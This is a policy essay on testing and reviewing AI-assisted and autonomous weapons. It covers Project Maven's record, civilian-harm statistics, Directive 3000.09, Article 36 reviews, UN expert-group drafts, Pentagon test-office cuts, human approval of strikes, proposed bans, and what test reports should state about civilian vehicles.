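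Some Maven insiders argue that software would have avoided such errors. Kraus reports that one told Manson "the machine can't be worse than a human". Judging by the published figures, that claim was wrong, at least for the software of the time. Analysts did better than the software on satellite images in 2021, and soldiers later did better at recognising tanks.

Another Maven team member claimed that faster deployment of AI would have saved the ten civilians killed by an American drone strike in Kabul in 2021. The military carried out that strike without Maven, so the failure was clearly human, but that doesn't show that Maven would have prevented it. Testing the claim would require giving the same footage, mixed with footage of real attackers, to the software and to a fresh group of analysts, then comparing their mistakes.

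### Why combat records seldom settle the matter

Combat records rarely include the civilians whom a system examined and correctly did not attack. Suppose investigators establish that a type of drone wrongly attacked 20 civilian vehicles in a campaign. The false-alarm rate would be 1% if its software had examined 2,000 civilian vehicles, but 0.01% if it had examined 200,000. Investigators could not tell which rate was correct from the attacks alone, and the software's logs would help only if somebody established what each recorded object was.

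CNA uses a simpler measure, the share of strikes that harmed civilians. Commanders can use it to notice when something is getting worse. In January 2011 it helped the international force in Afghanistan notice and reverse rising risks in several kinds of operation. But the measure combines strikes on misidentified targets with strikes on real targets that hurt bystanders, and Lewis and Ilachinski point out that it also depends on the enemy's tactics and the type of operation.

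Somalia is an example of how hard it is to infer a cause from such figures. In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) compared Airwars' records for the two years before Maven arrived there in December 2017 with the two years after. Alleged American strikes rose from 64 to 153, and the minimum number of civilian deaths rose from 25 to 79, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026).

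Much of the rise in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. Deaths per strike rose less, from about 0.4 to 0.5. Civilians were reportedly killed or injured in about one strike in seven before Maven and more than one in five afterwards. If the risk had stayed the same, a difference of that size could still appear by chance roughly one time in four, because there were so few strikes in the earlier period.

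The rules had also changed shortly before Maven arrived, when President Trump designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed and calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. The comparison therefore doesn't show that Maven killed civilians, though it counts against the claim that Maven visibly reduced harm to them. Maven's supporters have not backed that claim with data of their own.

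The underlying counts are also unreliable. If a weapon kills a farmer whom the software or a soldier mistook for a fighter, the military may well record him as a fighter at first, and only a later investigation can correct the error. Lewis and Ilachinski describe even the Afghan tracking system, one of the better ones, as far from perfect.

Official recording of civilian harm has since weakened in some places. Turse (2026) reported in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon cut staff who worked on protecting civilians and scrapped a records database. *US Bombs Somalia for 102nd Time This Year* reports that the American command for Africa stopped sharing its casualty estimates and civilian-harm assessments in 2025. In *Autonomous military targeting*, Overton (2026) criticises Britain's Ministry of Defence for failing to record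 civilian harm.

Governments sometimes acknowledge large numbers of deaths. In a report to Congress, the Pentagon accepted that two American attacks in Yemen in 2025 had killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). The same report claimed that American strikes on boats had killed none, and government officials quoted in Turse's *Total Whitewash* (2026) called it a "joke".

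Secrecy makes it hard to connect even a well-documented death to particular software. The number of strikes that Maven aided in Iraq and Syria remains classified, and the project has for years been exempt from US freedom of information requests. Maven's part in the Barisha attack became public only seven years later.

The results that do reach the public are a poor sample. A manufacturer can publish video of a successful test, as Anduril did after its six hits in Utah, and say nothing about a failed one. Journalists are much more likely to report a bombed school than a night when a drone passed over a hundred family cars and attacked none. Researchers therefore can't calculate an error rate by counting published successes and failures, however many there are.

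## How weapons reviewers and governments treat the gap

Governments have to judge a weapon before it has a combat record, so weapons reviewers depend on test results. The American policy on autonomous weapons and the recent UN drafts both call for realistic tests, but neither specifies how many civilians or civilian vehicles a test should include. The outcome of a review therefore depends heavily on how strictly the reviewer interprets "realistic".

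### Directive 3000.09

The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The results must give sufficient confidence that a weapon will work as anticipated in realistic operational environments, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. The weapon must finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator. It must also be robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. Testers must check the system again if engineers change its software or if it changes through machine learning.

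Senior officials must also approve autonomous weapons outside a few exempt categories, once before formal development and again before fielding. The exemptions include supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed ships against incoming attacks. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but not the legal review. After a waiver, the general testing requirements still formally apply, but the senior officials no longer have to check before fielding whether the tests were adequate.

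These are the terms of the 2023 version. The update the president ordered was due on September 3, 2026, and may change them.

Suppose a manufacturer reports that its drone found 57 of 60 armoured vehicles on a desert range with nothing else on it. A reviewer could reasonably accept this as evidence for using the drone against armoured columns in open desert, but should send the report back if the drone is meant for use near a town. The directive is meant to prevent "unintended engagements", which include attacks on people or objects that the operators did not mean to target. An attack on a bus would be one, and the reviewer cannot tell from the desert test how often that would happen.

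That reading best fits the directive's purpose, but a lenient reviewer could decide otherwise, because the desert's heat and dust were real and the directive sets no maximum false-alarm rate.

### Legal review under Article 36

Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The article does not prescribe any tests, and states do not have to publish their reviews. The United States has not joined the protocol but carries out legal reviews under its own policy.

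Ukraine's delegate told UN talks in September 2026 that some states outside the protocol have effective review procedures while some members have none, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

A legal reviewer would ask whether the drone can be aimed at a specific military objective and whether its effects can be limited as the law requires. The 57 detections help to show that the drone can find armoured vehicles in a desert, so they count against finding its use unlawful everywhere. But they don't support finding it lawful in a town, because detecting tanks doesn't show how the drone would respond to buses. A sensible reviewer would approve it for open desert only and require more tests before any wider use.

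Conditional approval works only if the officer who launches the drone knows the condition. The launch may come years after the review and in another country, and the officer may know only that the weapon passed.

Some software updates should also require a new review. At the UN talks, Britain proposed one for any modification with a "material impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. Lowering a drone's detection threshold should count as such a modification, even though the drone looks the same and performs better in the original test.

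It may also be unclear what reviewers must examine. The expert group's adopted definition covers weapons and technological components "operating together". Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that a sensor or an analytical program could fall within it merely because it may feed data to an autonomous weapon. Such components might then need an Article 36 review, though Sari considers it unclear whether states intended this. One benefit of a wide reading is that reviewers would have to look at the recogniser and sensor together, which matters for testing because a recogniser that works well with one sensor can fail with another.

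### The UN expert group's text

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026, a group of governmental experts worked on elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS).

Several clauses in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December 2025, bear on clean tests. One prohibits the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. Another calls for limits on the weapon's types of target, the duration and area of its operation, and the number of attacks it can make by itself. The draft also recommends confining the weapon to a defined perimeter and to military objects. Under the draft, states "should" make sure they understand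 a weapon's capabilities and limitations in its expected use, partly by testing it in realistic simulations of operational environments.

The prohibition on unforeseeable effects could matter more than the testing clause. If nobody has measured how often a drone mistakes buses for armoured carriers, a commander has little basis for anticipating what it will do on a busy road. A government could reply that "anticipated" does not require a measured rate, and the draft does not settle the point.

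The campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) told the experts in March that the draft's provisions on reviews and testing should become the basis for legal rules. By July, a new draft report called for tests in "realistic and variable operational environments" (International Committee of the Red Cross, *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, 2026). The Committee, a humanitarian organisation with a special role under the Geneva Conventions, welcomed that requirement but objected that the draft had dropped the restriction to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships.

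In the September session, delegates argued over the word "realistic". Australia wanted to restore it to the clause on simulations, and Mexico also preferred it, because tests should reflect the unpredictability of real combat. Ukraine's delegate interpreted it most strictly, saying that simulations must reproduce the actual circumstances of use. Under that interpretation, simulations for a weapon meant for towns would have to include civilians. Britain questioned whether simulations were needed in every case and suggested adding "when necessary", since other evidence might establish how a weapon would perform.

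The chair also changed a requirement to ensure that people understand the weapon into one to ensure that the weapon *can* be understood. According to the United Nations transcript of a later meeting, the reason was that understanding itself is difficult to ensure. The new version is easier to meet, because a manufacturer could satisfy it with a thorough manual even if no commander read it.

The group adopted its report by consensus on September 4. The chair's summary, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, lists human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, and a requirement that the weapon's anticipated effects in different circumstances can be understood. Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. The draft clauses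 on testing and on limits of area and duration therefore show what states discussed, but the adopted wording may differ.

Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), judged that the report from the talks did not reflect all the progress made but was a sufficient basis for negotiations. The report is not a treaty and does not oblige any government to test anything.

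### The November review conference

The treaty's members met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do with the report. They gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument and put off deciding whether it would be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). They did not agree to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

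*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording weakened during the last night. At about 2 a.m., the text still included a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30, after Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. Løvold criticizes the outcome, but JURIST reports the same result. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward".

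The mandate changed nothing for weapons reviewers because it leaves the content of the instrument open. Any new testing rule would have to come from the next two years of talks, and it might be voluntary.

### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

In the United States, the independent Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions before troops receive them. Congress created the office in 1983. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its civilian staff and give up functions that the law does not require.

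*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the order's effects. The testing office went from 126 civilian positions, 106 of them filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). After the order, it stopped overseeing 90 of its 173 programmes. The office decided that some of the 90 no longer needed oversight, but others had been cancelled or merged, so fewer than 90 active programmes lost it.

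Hegseth estimated that the changes would save $300 million a year and speed up the delivery of weapons. GAO accepts that the changes streamlined some processes, but found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Staff members told the auditors that the cuts raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented shortcomings. Coverage of the audit cites no case in which the cuts led to this.

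The audit covered weapons in general, so its relevance to tests without civilians is an inference. An official with too many programmes in unfamiliar fields is less likely to notice that a test of a drone for use in towns included no buses. The office also plans to use contractors' own tests, according to DOT&E's *2025 Annual Report*. Those tests would add useful data, but they may cover only the targets named in the contract.

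Outsiders may also find the gap harder to check. Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reported that two members of Congress asked Hegseth to justify the staff cuts and his decision to classify weapons reports that had been public.

In fiscal year 2024, the office received $10.6 million to expand its oversight of fast-track programmes, which bypass some of the usual steps in buying weapons, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). GAO now suggests that Congress consider whether it needs to require this oversight explicitly.

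### Keeping the weapon away from civilians

Commanders can respond to the gap by using a weapon only in conditions that match its tests. The Center for a New American Security took this view of undersea warfare, and the UN draft of December 2025 took a similar approach with its defined perimeter. The best argument for this restriction is that a test without civilians then represents the conditions of use, so reviewers can approve the weapon without testing it among thousands of civilian vehicles.

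The main objection is that civilians can enter an area after it has been checked. Suppose a surveillance drone finds no civilians in a valley ten kilometres across. The commander launches a loitering munition set to attack any armoured vehicle it finds within the next 90 minutes. Forty minutes later, a farmer drives a tractor and trailer into the valley. The commander's information was correct at launch, and the munition is still within its perimeter and time limit, but its software now has to classify an object that its testers never included.

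How often this happens depends on the traffic and the time in the air. If civilian vehicles enter independently at an average rate of λ per hour, the probability that at least one enters during t hours is

1 − e^(−λt).

If one civilian vehicle appears every four hours on average (λ = 0.25 per hour), the probability of encountering at least one is 31% in a 90-minute mission and 8% in a 20-minute one. These rates are hypothetical, and war can make them much higher, because families fleeing a battle may use roads that were empty the day before.

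The 8% is the chance of an encounter. To estimate the chance of a mistaken attack, the commander also needs the software's false-alarm rate on civilian vehicles, which a test without civilians cannot measure. So even a weapon meant for empty places needs some testing with civilians, unless something physically keeps them out or they have no practical way in.

Directive 3000.09 helps only partly. It requires a weapon to break off or consult its operator if it cannot finish the attack within the intended time and area, but this munition can stay within both limits and still hit the tractor. A shorter time limit, another check of the area just before the attack and a working abort signal would each reduce the danger. Jamming may disable the abort signal, so a cautious commander would not rely on it.

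### Putting civilians and confusers into the tests

Delegations such as Ukraine and Mexico want tests to reflect the real circumstances in which weapons are used, but neither specified how many civilian vehicles a test should include. DARPA's ASIMOV programme is paying for simulators that can place bystanders near a target. *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating AI* (Cummings, 2026) recommends more partnerships for testing AI in weapons, which could spread the cost of building test scenes with both civilians and targets.

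Mixed tests are useful because they directly measure a quantity that other tests miss, and they can reveal a fault that no other score would show. In the REBAR experiment, the simulated drone recognised civilians well and accomplished its missions, yet it still marked targets beside bystanders.

Testing is expensive because, under the rule of three, it takes thousands of civilian vehicles to support a claim of a very low false-alarm rate. Simulation and parked vehicles can reduce the cost. A harder problem is that a good result could encourage commanders to use the weapon where they otherwise would not. Software with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% will still wrongly report about 100 vehicles as targets if it examines 100,000 civilian vehicles in a city. Before the test, the same army might have used the weapon only in the desert and had no false alarms.

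This is a reason to limit what a good test result permits, but only a weak reason not to measure the rate, because armies under pressure may send untested weapons into cities too.

### Having a person approve each attack

STM claims that its Kargu-2 drone requires operator approval, and many governments support human control in a looser sense. Russia told the UN talks that human control helps ensure compliance with the law but that each state should choose its form. A state could then have a person examine every target, or have one set the mission and then watch.

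The best evidence for human approval comes from the American exercise with satellite images, in which analysts who checked the software's reports were right more than 95% of the time. People can also use knowledge that is not in the image. For example, a local liaison officer may know that the lorries on a certain road every Thursday are going to market.

Whether human approval protects civilians depends on what the operator can see and how long they have to decide. Suppose a drone flies at 50 metres per second towards a vehicle that its software has labelled an armoured carrier. Its thermal camera has a 10-degree field of view and produces an image 640 pixels wide. The table shows what the operator can see, and how much time they have, for a car 4.5 metres long and a person half a metre wide.

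| Distance to the vehicle | Time before impact | Length of the car in the image | Width of a person in the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 km | 60 seconds | 5 or 6 pixels | less than 1 pixel |
| 1 km | 20 seconds | 16 pixels | about 2 pixels |
| 500 m | 10 seconds | 33 pixels | about 4 pixels |

At 3 kilometres, the operator has a minute to decide but sees only a warm smudge. By the time the image might distinguish a family car from a military vehicle, ten seconds remain, including the signal delay and the time the drone needs to turn away. A better camera, a zoom lens, or a drone that can circle while the operator looks would help a great deal. The same approval procedure is therefore a much stronger safeguard with some drones and cameras than with others.

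The time headquarters staff have to approve each target depends on their workload. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. If ten people had split the work around the clock, each target could have had 14 minutes of one person's attention, and with a hundred people it could have had more than two hours. Nobody can tell from the number of strikes alone whether staff examined the targets properly.

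How well reviewers check the software's reports matters as much as whether they check them. If software wrongly reports 100 civilian vehicles as targets and the reviewers catch 90% of these errors, 10 remain. Reviewers who have got used to agreeing with the software might catch only 10%, which leaves 90. The December 2025 draft asked states to reduce automation bias, as this tendency to agree is known. Testers can measure it by mixing known civilian vehicles into the reports and recording how many the reviewers reject when working at wartime speed.

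The main objection is that armies want autonomous weapons partly because jamming cuts the link to the operator, and without the link nobody can approve the attack. A drone that returns or crashes harmlessly when the link fails keeps the safeguard of operator approval but loses much of its military value. If it carries on instead, the only safeguards are its software and whatever the operator checked before the link failed.

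### Prohibiting some systems

The ICRC wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Its proposed clause covers weapons triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, and weapons whose target profile represents a person. Stop Killer Robots also wants prohibitions on such weapons. *Machines should not make life and death decisions*, a December 2026 essay on the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, argues for a ban. The 98 states in the campaign's count are a broader group, since a state can want a binding instrument without wanting this prohibition.

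The strongest argument against using autonomous weapons to target people is that sensors cannot always establish a person's legal status, which can change without a visible sign. More test data would not solve this problem. The ICRC finds it difficult to envisage realistic combat in which such weapons could target people without a significant risk of legal violations against civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also warns that police forces or armed groups could acquire them.

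Russia sees no convincing case for new restrictions and argues that autonomous weapons can reduce harm. A serious argument against a ban is that soldiers also misidentify civilians, so it could rule out a future weapon that makes fewer mistakes than they do. No published measurement shows that such a weapon exists. A fair comparison would also have to account for a soldier's ability to wait, shout a warning or ask someone who knows the street. On present evidence, the ICRC has the stronger argument on weapons aimed at people in populated areas. The case for a ban is weaker where only enemy fighters could be present, although a fighter there can still surrender.

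For objects, the ICRC proposes a restriction instead of a ban. Autonomous weapons could attack only military objectives by nature, such as tanks, military radars and warships. Other objects can gain and lose military status, as in the ICRC's example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to civilian use before the strike. The bus was a lawful target when someone chose it but is protected when the weapon arrives. A tank's status is far less likely to change in this way.

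This restriction controls what a commander may send the weapon to attack, but the recogniser can still make mistakes. A drone ordered to attack only tanks complies with the restriction, but it will attack a bus if its software labels the bus a tank, endangering the people inside even though the weapon does not target people. A government that adopted both of the ICRC's proposals would still need to test its anti-tank drones around civilian traffic.

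### What a useful test report would state

A test report would help reviewers most if it let them compare the tested conditions with the intended use. The table gives entries for a hypothetical drone meant to operate around a farming town. Before the test, the buyer set a maximum false-alarm rate of 0.1% on civilian vehicles.

| Item | Example entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian objects present | 600 different vehicles: 400 cars, 120 lorries, 50 buses, 30 tractors; no people on foot | Follows from the statistical evidence |
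| False-alarm bound | No mistakes; rate below 0.5% with 95% confidence; the 0.1% claim is unresolved | Rule of three; *R-BED* for fixing the limit first and for "unresolved" |
| Results per scene | Open road: 48 of 50 military vehicles found, no false alarms on 350 civilian ones. Market street: 31 of 50 found, none on 250 | Follows from the image experiments and field results |
| Background controls | Accuracy on the full image, on the background alone and on the vehicle alone | Shaya's recommendation for radar recognisers |
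| Conditions not tested | Snow, night, jamming, bystanders close to a target | Follows from the evidence; the UN drafts ask more generally that states understand a weapon's limitations |

None of the legal documents requires this list. Article 36 requires a legal conclusion and Directive 3000.09 requires sufficient confidence, so a government could adopt the list without waiting for a treaty.

The drone found 79 of 100 military vehicles overall but missed 19 of the 50 in the market street, which the total alone doesn't show. The bound on the false-alarm rate also needs a breakdown by vehicle type, because 30 tractors are too few to support a claim that the rate would be low in a farming town.

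If a person has to approve each attack, the report should also include what that person saw, how long they had and how many of the software's false alarms they rejected. This also follows from the evidence, mainly the wide differences between careful and hurried checking.

The list of untested conditions would cost the least to produce because it requires no further trials. An officer planning a night attack in the snow could see from it that the drone has not been tested at night, in snow, or with people on foot.
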